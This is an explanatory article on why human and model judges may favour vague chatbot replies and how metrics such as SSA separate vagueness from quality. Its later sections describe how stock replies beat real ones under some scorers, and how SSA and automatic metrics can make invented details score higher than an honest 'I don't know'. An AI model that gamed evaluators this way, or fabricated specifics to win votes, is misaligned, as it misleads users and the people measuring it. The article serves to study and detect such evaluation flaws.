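# Vague replies in chatbot evaluation: why judges may prefer them and how to tell vagueness from quality

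## What a vague reply is and how chatbots are compared

A vague reply is one that would fit many other messages about as well as the one it answers. Researchers also call such replies generic, and neural-network chatbots have long tended to produce them. Vague replies complicate evaluation because developers mostly compare chatbots by having people or other models pick the better reply, and a vague reply can do well in these comparisons while giving the user very little.

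Suppose a user writes "I love tennis." One chatbot answers "That's nice," and another answers "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to explain what raters should look for in Meena, a Google chatbot. Both replies make sense, but "That's nice" would work just as well after news of a new job or a weekend plan, where the Federer reply would make no sense.

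*Appropriateness* is a rater's judgement that a reply is acceptable in its context, which is everything the two parties said before it, including the user's latest message. Both tennis replies are appropriate. *Relevance* is the reply's connection to the context. Liang and Li (2021) settled on this definition in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* after surveying 105 papers. Both replies are relevant to some degree. *Specificity* is a close connection to this context in particular, and only the Federer reply is specific. *Generality* is the range of other contexts in which the same reply would be acceptable.

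A reply can be more or less general, depending on which other contexts one considers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." The other is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The vaguer answer would not fit a conversation about tennis rackets, but it would fit nearly any question about exercise, whether from a marathon runner or someone with a bad knee.

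Bharadwaj and colleagues define vagueness as broad statements that touch on many aspects superficially when concrete information would have addressed the question. The tennis example uses a different criterion, whether a reply would also fit another conversation. Replies that meet one criterion usually meet the other, since claims without specifics tend to fit many questions. But a chatbot that pasted the same detailed paragraph on visceral fat under every exercise question would give concrete but generic replies.

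### Brevity, hedging, politeness and ignorance

Take a user who writes that the leaves of their tomato seedlings have turned purple underneath, and asks what is wrong. One chatbot returns a numbered plan: review the growing conditions, including light, water and temperature; make sure the plant has balanced nutrition; watch for changes and adjust care gradually. Each step has its own heading and a few sentences of explanation. The answer is long, tidy and hard to fault, and it would serve equally well for a drooping fern or a lemon tree that drops its leaves. Another chatbot answers "Probably the cold soil." That is four words, and they fit hardly any other message. (Cold soil keeps seedlings from taking up phosphorus, and purple undersides are a common sign of the shortage.)

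Length and organisation are separate from vagueness, and Bharadwaj and colleagues treat verbosity, list formatting, jargon and excessive agreement as distinct features. Hedging is also separate, since adding "probably" to a diagnosis of cold soil tells the user how certain the diagnosis is without making it less specific. Opening with "Sorry to hear about the seedlings" doesn't make it less specific either, but a reply that is only polite, such as "Sorry to hear that," is very general.

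"I don't know" can follow almost any question, so it counts as vague under the definition above even when it is honest. "I don't know whether that variety goes purple naturally" is just as honest but specific to one conversation. People sometimes choose the general form on purpose. *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation* (2017) gives the example of saying "I don't know what you are talking about" to show that one has not understood. Calling a reply vague therefore means that it fits many contexts, and it may still be a good reply.

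### Grice's maxims of quantity and relation

The philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the standard account of how a remark can be on topic and still not give the listener what they need. Grice held that people who talk together expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He sorted these expectations into four categories: quantity, quality, relation and manner. The first maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the purposes of the exchange require, and a second, which Grice thought disputable, is to say no more than that. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant." Quality concerns truth and evidence, and manner concerns clarity.

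*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) applies Grice's maxims to chatbots, using the question "What colour is grass?" as an example. The reply "I like pizza" breaks the maxim of relation, and "Grass is purple" breaks the maxim of quality. "I don't know" does respond to the question, but it breaks the maxim of quantity.

Similarly, "That's nice" satisfies the maxim of relation because it responds to what the tennis lover said, but it gives them no new information and nothing to build on. An acknowledgement, a compliment or a broad remark on the topic is enough to satisfy relation. Grice conceded that the terse wording of "Be relevant" hides problems about what kinds of relevance there are. The maxim of quantity is harder to satisfy because it requires a reply to be informative enough.

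That level depends on the purpose of the exchange. The tennis lover may only want company, and Grice allowed that the purpose of a casual conversation can be indefinite enough to give the speakers a lot of latitude. Two reasonable raters could therefore disagree about whether "That's nice" falls short at all. The numbered plan is much harder to defend, because the gardener needs a cause.

One of Grice's examples is close to a generic reply in the sense used here. A teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Everything in the letter is about the pupil, but it would also fit most other students. The reader knows the teacher could have said more and concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Someone rating a single reply from an unfamiliar chatbot usually cannot reason this way, because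 they do not know what else it could have said.

A speaker can also have a good reason for giving too little information. In another of Grice's examples, someone who is asked where a friend lives answers "Somewhere in the South of France" because he lacks the evidence to name a town. Khayrallah and Sedoc similarly hold that "I don't know" violates the maxim of quantity if the system could have given a better or more informative answer.

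### How evaluators compare chatbots

Evaluators can ask people to rate one chatbot at a time, often on a five-point scale, or to choose between two. Either judgment can be about a single reply or a whole conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested these combinations with paid crowdworkers. In the turn-by-turn comparison, the worker chats with what looks like one partner but sees two candidate replies at each of the partner's turns, one from each model. The worker answers the question "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" and the chosen reply becomes the partner's reply. In the whole-conversation comparison, workers read two finished chats and pick the speaker they would rather talk to.

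No design was best in every case. Having judges choose between models turn by turn worked well when the models clearly differed in how appropriate their replies were in context. Having them choose between whole conversations worked better for differences that took several turns to show. Rating each model on its own worked well for similar models that differed slightly in quality, such as two sizes of the same system, though people are less reliable at rating one thing on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart.

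Whether evaluators judge single turns or whole conversations matters a good deal for vague replies. "That's interesting, tell me more" is a decent reply once but tiresome the third time, and an evaluator who sees only isolated replies can't notice the repetition. Smith and colleagues name repetition across turns as the kind of fault that single-turn evaluation misses.

Evaluators also have to decide where the conversations come from. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote or gathered 1,477 fixed contexts of one to three turns and collected each chatbot's reply to every one. They also had people chat live with each chatbot about anything they liked, for 14 to 28 turns, and collected 100 of these conversations per chatbot. Fixed contexts test every chatbot on the same messages, but the result depends on who picked them. For example, a set full of openers like "How are you?" rarely calls for a specific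 reply. Live conversation removes that bias, but each chatbot then faces different messages, shaped partly by its own earlier replies.

The judge may be a crowdworker, an expert, an ordinary user or a model. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a reply or choose the better of two. It can also judge whole conversations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), the same models score one conversation from 0 to 10 and, separately, pick the more successful of two. Developers train a reward model on human choices to give any reply a numerical score, which they then use to train or rank chatbots. Bharadwaj and colleagues call both LLM judges and reward models "preference models" because they stand in for human preference.

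### From choices to a ranking

A chatbot's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge chooses its reply. If the judge prefers chatbot A's reply to chatbot B's in 60 of 100 comparisons, A's win rate against B is 60%.

The best-known source of such comparisons is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where a user types any message, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask for choices because it is hard to get so many different people to grade by one standard. A user who cannot decide may keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad." Across roughly the first 243,000 conversations, the average length was 1.3 turns, so most votes rest on a single exchange and users have little chance to tire of a stock phrase.

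Raw win rates depend on the opposition, and a model that has met only weak rivals will look strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that it beats chatbot $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A chatbot's chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between its strength and its opponent's. Equal strengths give each a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 gives the stronger one about 75%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes together, so even two chatbots that were never compared directly can be placed on one scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Arena counts each tie as both a win and a loss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the method assumes that the comparisons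 are a fair sample and that a chain of match-ups links every model to every other. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, with the scores of two replies in place of the strengths of two chatbots.

The differences at the top of the table are small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Arena's overall ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, in which first place has 1,527 points and tenth place has 1,501. On the usual chess convention, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, a 26-point lead means the first-place model would win about 54 of 100 votes against the tenth-place model, so any habit of style that shifted four votes in 100 would close the gap.

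### One score for two kinds of fit

Suppose raters give both tennis replies 4 out of 5. Other raters see the same replies after each of a hundred unrelated messages, where "That's nice" averages 3.5 and the Federer reply averages 1.2. (These numbers are invented.) A reply's context dependence is its score in the original conversation minus its average score after the unrelated messages. This is 0.5 for "That's nice" and 2.8 for the Federer reply. The two replies got the same original score, but most of the score for "That's nice" did not depend on the message it answered.

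An ordinary rating of appropriateness records only the 4, and a preference vote shows at most which total was higher. Broad criteria make this problem worse, and they are common. Of the 105 papers that Liang and Li surveyed, 40 asked raters to judge "overall quality." Liang and Li found that criterion too vague for workers to judge and proposed dropping it, along with appropriateness. They also proposed dropping specificity because they thought readability, relevance and consistency already covered it, but "That's nice" can meet all three without being specific. Their proposed criterion of informativeness, the amount of new information in a reply, would give "That's nice" a low score, but it would give a high score to a reply full of facts that could follow any question on the subject.

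Collecting more votes narrows the margin of error around a chatbot's strength, but that strength still combines how well its replies answer the messages they were given with how much judges would have liked the same replies after any other message.

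## Why a judge may score the vaguer reply higher

There are several explanations for why a judge might favour a reply that could follow almost any message. Only one, people's readiness to see themselves in general statements, is supported by a long series of experiments, and those used personality sketches, not chatbot replies. Some explanations imply that a chatbot's own users would judge better than crowdworkers, but one implies that they would judge worse.

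### Every detail can be wrong

Suppose a gardener asks two chatbots about tomato seedlings that have turned purple. The first says that the soil is too cold, cold roots take up little phosphorus, a heat mat will fix the problem, and new leaves will come in green within two weeks. The second suggests reviewing the growing conditions and adjusting care gradually. A judge looking for mistakes can dispute four claims in the first reply and almost nothing in the second.

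If a reply has $k$ checkable details, and the judge considers each one wrong with probability $q$ regardless of the others, the chance that the judge finds no fault is

$$P(\text{no fault found}) = (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $k = 4$, the chance of no faults is 66%, compared with 100% for a reply with no details. With ten details, it falls to 35%. A judge who compared the gardener's two replies only on faults, and tossed a coin if they found none, would choose the vague one 67% of the time.

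Real judges also like useful details, which favors the detailed reply. But in this example, the judge would have to prefer the detailed reply in at least 76% of the cases where it looked faultless for it to win half of all comparisons. If $q$ were 0.02 instead, 54% would be enough.

The formula overstates the penalty when errors tend to occur together. If the soil isn't cold, the advice about the heat mat is probably wrong too. In the extreme case where the four claims are either all right or all wrong, the detailed reply has no errors 90% of the time.

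$q$ covers both false details that the judge catches and true details that the judge wrongly doubts. An expert judge, such as an experienced gardener, catches more of the false details and doubts fewer of the true ones. Expert judging therefore removes most of the penalty on an accurate chatbot, while a chatbot that makes things up does worse, as it should. Users who can try the advice gain a similar advantage, but usually only after they have voted.

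The arithmetic above describes an imagined judge, and the claim that real judges work the same way is only a proposal. Adiwardana and colleagues found that a trivial bot with two stock replies did well when raters judged only whether replies made sense. The proposal fits this finding, but so do other explanations.

### Raters who did not write the message

Crowdworkers usually judge replies to a stranger's message. They can't ask what the stranger meant, and they may not recognise a person or joke the reply mentions. To someone who has never heard of Roger Federer, "I can't get enough of Roger Federer" is a puzzling answer to "I love tennis."

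In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) suspected a problem of this kind when crowdworkers preferred their chatbot's replies to those of real people. The Microsoft researchers had trained DialoGPT on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. They sampled 2,000 Reddit contexts and showed each pair of replies to three crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The workers judged which reply was more relevant, more informative and more likely to have been written by a human.

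The standard mid-sized DialoGPT came close to the human replies, and one variant beat them. Workers preferred the variant's replies on relevance by 48% to 43%, with the rest neutral, and on informativeness by 50% to 46%. They even found its replies more human-like than the human ones, also by 50% to 46%.

Zhang and colleagues had not expected this. They attribute it to the human replies, many of which were erratic or idiosyncratic, or depended on internet memes the judges did not know. One judge objected that "I was today years old when I realized this," a common online joke, did not seem human-like. They also suggest that a well-trained model's replies fall near the middle of the range of plausible answers, while any one person's reply can be far from it. An outsider would presumably find replies near the middle easier to follow.

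The winning variant had a step that worked against vague replies, so this result isn't evidence that judges favored vagueness. The variant generated 16 candidate replies to each message, used a second model to estimate how probable the message was given each reply, and kept the reply with the highest estimate. A bland reply could follow many different messages, so it makes no particular one very probable and tends to be rejected. Crowdworkers preferred this variant to the standard model by 52% to 40% on relevance and by 54% to 41% on informativeness.

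So these workers seem to have liked content they could follow. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the human replies scored lower because they included details the workers didn't recognize. A vague reply would then have an advantage over a specific one full of unfamiliar references, but not over one that anybody could understand. Length may also have affected the scores, since the variant's replies averaged about 17 words and the human replies about 13.

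The experiment found a preference for the variant, but the explanation came afterwards. Testing it would require comparing raters who know the memes with raters who don't. If the explanation is correct, the problem should shrink when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, because they know what they meant and are more likely to get the joke. Subject expertise would help raters judge technical claims, but it wouldn't give them any particular advantage with Reddit memes.

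### General statements that feel personal

The psychologist Bertram Forer wanted to show his introductory class how easily a general description can win people's approval. As he reported in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949), he had 39 students fill in a questionnaire about topics such as their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." A quiz that day gave Forer an excuse to seat the students too far apart to compare sketches.

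Before he revealed the trick, the students rated how well the sketch captured the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 to 5. The mean rating was 4.26, and 34 of 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. All but one accepted the statement about self-criticism, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

Forer thought that people recognise such traits in themselves without noticing how common they are in others. Similarly, a user may see that a reply fits their message without considering how many other messages it would fit.

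Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect and have replicated it many times. Dickson and Kelly reviewed the research in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985) and found that most participants rate such profiles as good or excellent descriptions of themselves. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology undergraduates took a fake personality test online. Eighty-five percent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

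Forer's experiment shows that general statements can score very well, but it had no specific sketch for comparison, so it doesn't show that they beat specific ones. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene that comes closer to testing this. Students rated a generic profile as more accurate than one drawn from their real results on a standard personality inventory, but also as less individual. Apparently people can notice that a description would suit anyone, at least when a researcher asks them directly, but judges voting for the better reply aren't asked about this.

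Most of these studies also found that people rate a sketch as more accurate when they believe it is meant for them specifically than when they believe it is true of people in general. A chatbot's reply answers the user's own message, so it may get the same boost, but these experiments didn't involve chatbots.

Dickson and Kelly object to calling the participants gullible. Many of these statements are accepted because they are true, and because people have nothing to compare them with. If the lack of comparison matters, the effect should be weaker when a judge sees two replies side by side than when a judge rates one alone.

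Forer's data also count against the simplest version of fault-finding. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two of the 39 had marked all 13 statements as true. At least 14 students therefore gave full marks to a sketch containing something they had rejected or doubted. When people judge statements about themselves, as these students did, an overall sense of fit may outweigh one or two wrong statements. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more likely to mislead than ratings of each statement, which is a reason to be wary of a single preference vote.

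Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that using the chatbot's own users as judges could strengthen the preference for vague replies. A crowdworker reading someone else's conversation has no reason to feel that the reply describes them, but the user does. Replacing crowdworkers with users may therefore reduce the problem of unfamiliar references but make general statements more appealing.

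Expertise seems to help people tell a generic sketch from a real one, though not always. In one study that Dickson and Kelly review, first-year psychology students saw no difference in information value or usefulness between the two, while clinical psychology students rated the real one higher on both. In another, personnel managers accepted generic sketches as readily as college students did. Rutledge (1995) found that students' sophistication and their initial confidence in the test both helped predict how accurate and unique they found a profile. If the same holds for chatbots, users who already trust one may be easier to please with general advice.

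### Evasive replies and the Turing test

ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, imitates a psychotherapist by following simple rules. It mostly turns the user's statements into questions or asks for more, so its replies assert very little. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, used it as a baseline in two sets of Turing tests, in which an interrogator tries to tell people from machines by exchanging text messages.

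*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes the first set, in which each interrogator talked to one partner at a time on a public website. ELIZA passed as human in 22% of 171 games. The best GPT-3.5 version passed 20% of the time, and GPT-4 passed between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on its instructions. Real people passed 66% of the time.

The second set was harder for the machines, because the interrogator talked to a person and a machine at once and had to choose between them. Jones and Bergen (2025) report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that interrogators chose ELIZA over the real person in 31 of 133 games (23%). Interrogators picked GPT-4o with minimal instructions in 21% of its games, and GPT-4.5 with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture in 73%.

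In 2023 Jones and Bergen suggested that ELIZA's "conservative responses" had helped it, since a program that asserts almost nothing makes no explicit errors for a judge to count. They also suggested that ELIZA lacked the wordiness and helpfulness that people associate with language models, and some interrogators said they thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. In 2025 they found that many interrogators had chosen ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

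Rudeness and unhelpfulness have little to do with vagueness, and neither would normally make a reply better. Jones and Bergen drew these explanations from the conversations and from the reasons interrogators gave. They did not compare an evasive ELIZA with a more forthcoming one, so the benefit of evasion is still a hypothesis.

The two Turing tests also contain evidence that vague replies can count against a chatbot. ELIZA lost more than three quarters of its games in both. In 2023, interrogators often decided that a partner was an AI because its replies seemed generic. In 2025, their verdicts were among the most accurate when they cited how a partner handled questions, for example by always asking one back, which is ELIZA's main technique. One interrogator was 85% confident that Meta's Llama 3.1 was the human because it "gave specific answers instead of more vague answers," but the vaguer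 partner was the real person.

Interrogators who knew something about language models were more accurate overall in 2023, but in 2025 this knowledge had no consistent effect. Users who need help have a different advantage because they can tell when their question is still unanswered. Someone asking about their purple seedlings would probably tire of ELIZA faster than someone making small talk for five minutes.

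### Scorers that learn from human ratings

Dickson and Kelly warned that clients' praise could encourage clinicians to write vague, general interpretations. A model that learns from people's ratings could develop the same tendency. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues acknowledged this risk in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which introduced ADEM, an early attempt at such a model. They collected crowdworkers' appropriateness scores for 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, then trained ADEM to predict the scores from the conversation, the reply and a human-written reference reply.

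Lowe and colleagues wrote that humans often give generic replies high scores because such replies are appropriate in many contexts, and that a model trained to predict those scores will "exhibit the same behaviour." They cited earlier work for the human tendency and did not test how much of it ADEM, their scoring model, had learned. They did balance the training data so that ADEM could not use length to predict the score, because they believed that people rate short replies higher for often being more generic.

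One of their examples shows what the habit might look like. A Twitter user asks, "were the oysters worth the wait?" The reply "they were!" got 5 out of 5 from a human rater and 3.1 from ADEM. The reply "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it" got 3 from the human and 3.4 from ADEM, so ADEM ranked a vague and rather odd reply above the direct answer. This is one conversation with one human score per reply, so it can't establish a pattern.

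Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested ADEM more systematically. They took Twitter conversations whose original replies people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, and replaced each original reply with the same stock reply. "Fantastic! how are you?" outscored the original reply in 87% of cases, with a mean score of 3.18 against 2.75.

Other results from the same tests suggest that this comes from a fault other than a learned preference for generic replies. The stock replies "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" and "I will do" averaged 2.65 and 2.69, slightly below the original replies' 2.75. If ADEM had simply learned to reward generality, these should have scored well too. ADEM also gave the original replies the same average score when Sai and colleagues reversed the word order.

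ADEM gave nearly everything a score close to 2.75. It represents the conversation and each reply as lists of numbers and multiplies these together to get a score. Sai and colleagues attribute the similar scores to this design, arguing that this kind of model pushes the lists for different replies close together. They also searched a large collection of tweets for replies that ADEM would score highly. Human annotators gave its top choices an average of only 1.9 out of 5, so its high scores could not have reflected human taste in those cases.

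A scorer that can hardly tell one reply from another still helps a vague chatbot. A chatbot that answered "I will do" to everything would have trailed the well-liked human replies by only 0.06 points. Ratings from users or experts might correct a preference for vagueness that a scorer learned from people, but they would do little to fix this separate problem. The ADEM results leave it plausible that scorers inherit such a preference, and Bharadwaj and colleagues later examined this idea in newer preference models.

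## Asking whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific

To find out how much an evaluation rewards vague replies, an evaluator can enter a constant-reply bot, which answers every message with the same one or two stock replies. Any chatbot could match this bot's score without reading the message. Sai and colleagues tested ADEM this way by giving it stock replies to score, and the test also works on human raters.

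### GenericBot

Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok." It replied to the same 1,477 fixed contexts as the other chatbots, and five crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense. They labelled 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that had come close to human replies in its developers' tests.

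Chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples gives the difference a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1477} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1477}} \approx 0.0174$$

or 1.74 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is about 4.6 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap that size less than once in 100,000 tries.

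The samples weren't really independent. The Google team started with 315 single messages and extended them into conversations of two and three turns, so many contexts share an opening. Even if only the 315 openings counted as separate tests, the gap would still be 2.1 standard errors.

Hiring more raters would not remove the gap either, since the raters weren't making a mistake. They only had to judge whether a reply made sense, and "I don't know" does make sense after "What is your favorite island in the world?"

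DialoGPT was at a disadvantage because Microsoft had not released the model that filtered out bland candidates in DialoGPT's best variant, or the code for choosing words. The Google researchers wrote their own version of that code. The complete DialoGPT might have beaten GenericBot, but GenericBot would still have scored 70%. Cleverbot, a public chatbot unrelated to Microsoft, also scored lower than GenericBot, at about 60% on the same contexts.

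A few of GenericBot's labelled replies suggest when a constant reply stops making sense. In one conversation, a speaker names Fiji as their favourite island, and the other asks what is nice about it. Raters decided that "I don't know" made no sense there, presumably because someone with a favourite island should be able to say why they like it. They also rejected "ok" as a reply to "You know nothing, Jon Snow!" GenericBot would probably score lower in an evaluation with longer conversations, because speakers would already have said more that their later replies must be consistent with.

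The floor therefore applies only to one set of contexts and one question, and evaluators need to measure it again when they change either. Most of the Google contexts were small talk about likes, feelings and hobbies. A chatbot that gives advice would beat "ok" too easily. A better stock reply would be the most plausible vague advice the evaluator can write, such as "It depends on a few factors, so start with the basics and adjust as you go." In a head-to-head evaluation, the floor is the constant-reply bot's win rate against each real chatbot.

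### Adding a question about specificity

Adiwardana and colleagues fixed the problem by asking raters two questions. Raters first use common sense to judge whether the reply is completely reasonable in context. If anything seems confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, they mark the reply "does not make sense," and it automatically counts as not specific. If the reply does make sense, they then judge whether it is specific to the context. In the tennis example, both replies make sense, but only the Federer reply is specific.

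Sensibleness is the share of replies that make sense, and specificity is the share that make sense and are also specific. The Google team averaged the two to get the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA:

$$\text{SSA} = \frac{\text{sensibleness} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. DialoGPT scored 62% on sensibleness and 39% on specificity, so its SSA is (62 + 39) / 2, or about 51%. Including specificity puts DialoGPT well ahead of GenericBot, which had the higher sensibleness score.

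Liang and Li surveyed 105 chatbot papers from 2016 to 2020 and found that only three used specificity as a criterion, while 12 used appropriateness and 29 used relevance.

There is little reason to think that asking raters whether a reply looks like something a person would say would catch vague replies that a question about sense had missed. Adiwardana and colleagues asked about human-likeness as a check, and found that differences in sensibleness accounted for 99% of the variation in human-likeness between chatbots, and differences in specificity for 89%. These figures come from a handful of chatbots, and the two scores tend to rise together, so they don't show how much each one affects human-likeness on its own.

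### What an average leaves out

SSA in effect gives a reply no points if it makes no sense, half a point if it makes sense but is generic, and a full point if it is also specific. A bot that gave the same generic reply every time would therefore score 50% if that reply always made sense, which is close to DialoGPT's score.

Specificity is also easy to misread on its own, because replies that make no sense count as not specific. DialoGPT scored 39%, and the other 61% of its replies include the 38% that made no sense. Among the replies that did make sense, 63% (39/62) were specific. The table gives this share for people and for each chatbot with both scores reported by the Google team.

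| Speaker | Contexts | Sensible | Specific | Specific among sensible | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | Fixed | 70% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | Fixed | 62% | 39% | 63% | 51% |
| People | Fixed | 94% | 69% | 73% | 82% |
| XiaoIce | Live | 45% | 17% | 38% | 31% |
| Mitsuku | Live | 72% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | Live | 68% | 45% | 66% | 56% |
| People | Live | 97% | 75% | 77% | 86% |

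On the fixed contexts, DialoGPT's specificity was 39%, 30 points lower than people's. If its replies had made sense as often as people's did, and 63% of the sensible ones had still been specific, its specificity would have been 59%. So about two thirds of the shortfall came from replies that didn't make sense, and the other third came from vagueness. A developer who saw only the 39% might try to make DialoGPT's replies more detailed, when getting them to make sense would do more good.

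Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for human-like conversation five times, tied with Cleverbot on SSA. Mitsuku made sense more often, but 32% of its replies were sensible and generic, compared with 23% of Cleverbot's. Adiwardana and colleagues thought that Cleverbot's replies were more often close to nonsense and lacked a consistent personality. Despite the tie, users might prefer Mitsuku if they want a safe companion, or Cleverbot if they are easily bored.

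The tie also depends on giving a generic reply half a point. Mitsuku scores higher than Cleverbot if a generic reply gets more than about 0.56 of a point, and lower if it gets less. GenericBot's result depends much less on this value, since it would overtake DialoGPT only if a generic reply got more than 0.83 of a point. Publishing the shares of nonsensical, generic and specific replies lets readers choose their own weights.

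### How specific people are, and how well raters agree

People's replies were almost always sensible, but about a quarter were too generic to count as specific, both on the fixed contexts and in live conversations between Google volunteers. Adiwardana and colleagues attribute the generic replies to people briefly lacking ideas, interest or knowledge.

That can't be the whole explanation, because sometimes a general reply is the right one. In one of the volunteers' conversations, someone describes plans for an all-day hike, and the other person answers "nice! sounds fun!" This reply is fine, even though it would fit many other messages. A chatbot that scored 100% on specificity would have to put a detail into every greeting and goodbye, so the human scores of 69% and 75% are better targets.

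Raters found specificity harder to judge than sense. In evaluations of different versions of Meena, pairs of raters agreed about sense 76% of the time and about specificity 66% of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagreed with how often they would have done so by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

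An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sensibleness had an alpha of 0.42 and specificity 0.30, so raters disagreed about specificity 70% as often as they would have by chance.

With agreement this low, the label on any single reply is unreliable, even when five raters vote on it. The share of replies labeled specific across a whole evaluation is much steadier, because individual disagreements mostly cancel out. When the team evaluated the same Meena model seven times on the fixed contexts, with fresh replies each time, the standard deviation of its SSA was only 2 percentage points. Evaluators can use specificity labels to compare chatbots, but should be careful about using them to identify individual vague replies.

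Consistent results can still be wrong if raters share a mistaken idea of what "specific" means. Some of the published labels look odd if a specific reply should fit few other messages. When Cleverbot answered "You know nothing, Jon Snow!" with "Am not jon snow," raters called the reply sensible but not specific, even though it would make sense almost nowhere else. In another conversation, they labeled Meena's "So how do you know?" as specific, although it could follow nearly any claim.

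These are two labels among thousands, and the raters may have made mistakes. But it is hard to judge whether a reply would suit dozens of other contexts, because raters see only one and have to imagine the rest. It would be easier to check whether the reply shares a word with the message or is interesting.

If raters do rely on shared words, they could rate a formulaic reply as specific. In one conversation, a user told Meena about fishing for bass, and five of Meena's replies began with "Cool!" and then asked a question related to fish. Most of the questions were reasonable, but the last was "What do you catch with catfish?", and the user had to explain that a catfish is a fish, not a lure.

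An evaluator who suspects this problem could add a baseline slightly more sophisticated than GenericBot, such as a bot that copies a noun from the user's message into "Cool! What kind of ___ do you like?" This would show how high a specificity score a chatbot can get by copying alone. Nobody appears to have reported running such a bot alongside GenericBot.

### Older schemes with a grade for generic replies

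Other researchers gave generic replies a separate grade. Their schemes date from when chatbots produced far more nonsense than they do now, but the schemes handle some cases that the two Google questions do not.

For *Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018), crowdworkers graded chatbots' replies to lines from film scripts from 0 to 2. Irrelevant or garbled replies got a 0. Replies that were usable but "too generic," such as "I don't know," got a 1. Replies that were relevant, natural and informative, or that kept the conversation going, got a 2. Half the average grade is a score built like SSA, in which a generic reply gets half credit.

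Their results show how generic replies can raise an average. Two of the five chatbots, VHRED and DG-AIL, each earned a 2 for 12% of their replies. DG-AIL still had the higher average, 0.53 to 0.49, because 29% of its replies were usable but generic, compared with 25% for VHRED. Replacing nonsense with vague replies is an improvement, but a reader who saw only the averages might think DG-AIL had more good replies.

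Li and colleagues also told crowdworkers to award a 2 when a reply was the only one possible. This gives a general reply full credit when no other reply would fit, something the Google questions never allow. But crowdworkers must then decide what else the chatbot could have said, which is harder than judging whether the reply is generic.

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) studied made-up facts in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. They gave chatbots a passage of text to draw on, and three trained annotators labeled each of about 12,000 replies as fully supported by the passage, containing something unsupported, or generic, meaning "too bland or not specific enough to be sharing any new information." About 70% of the replies contained something unsupported, and 6% were generic.

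Dziri and colleagues kept generic replies separate from unsupported ones because an acknowledgement or an honest "I'm not sure" does less harm than a false statement. But when they scored the replies with automatic metrics that compare a reply's words or meaning with the passage, many gave generic replies a lower median score than unsupported ones. A developer who relied on these metrics would have had a reason to replace honest but vague replies with made-up claims.

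SSA can create the same incentive. When a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question, "I don't know" scores half a point if raters think it makes sense. An invented detail scores a full point if raters miss the error and nothing if they catch it, so inventing scores higher on average when they would miss it more than half the time. Meena once recommended *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, and when the user asked who the main characters were, it named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck, who are in neither film. Raters who didn't know the films and didn't look them up could easily have judged that answer both sensible and specific. Evaluators who reward specificity therefore need to check facts separately.

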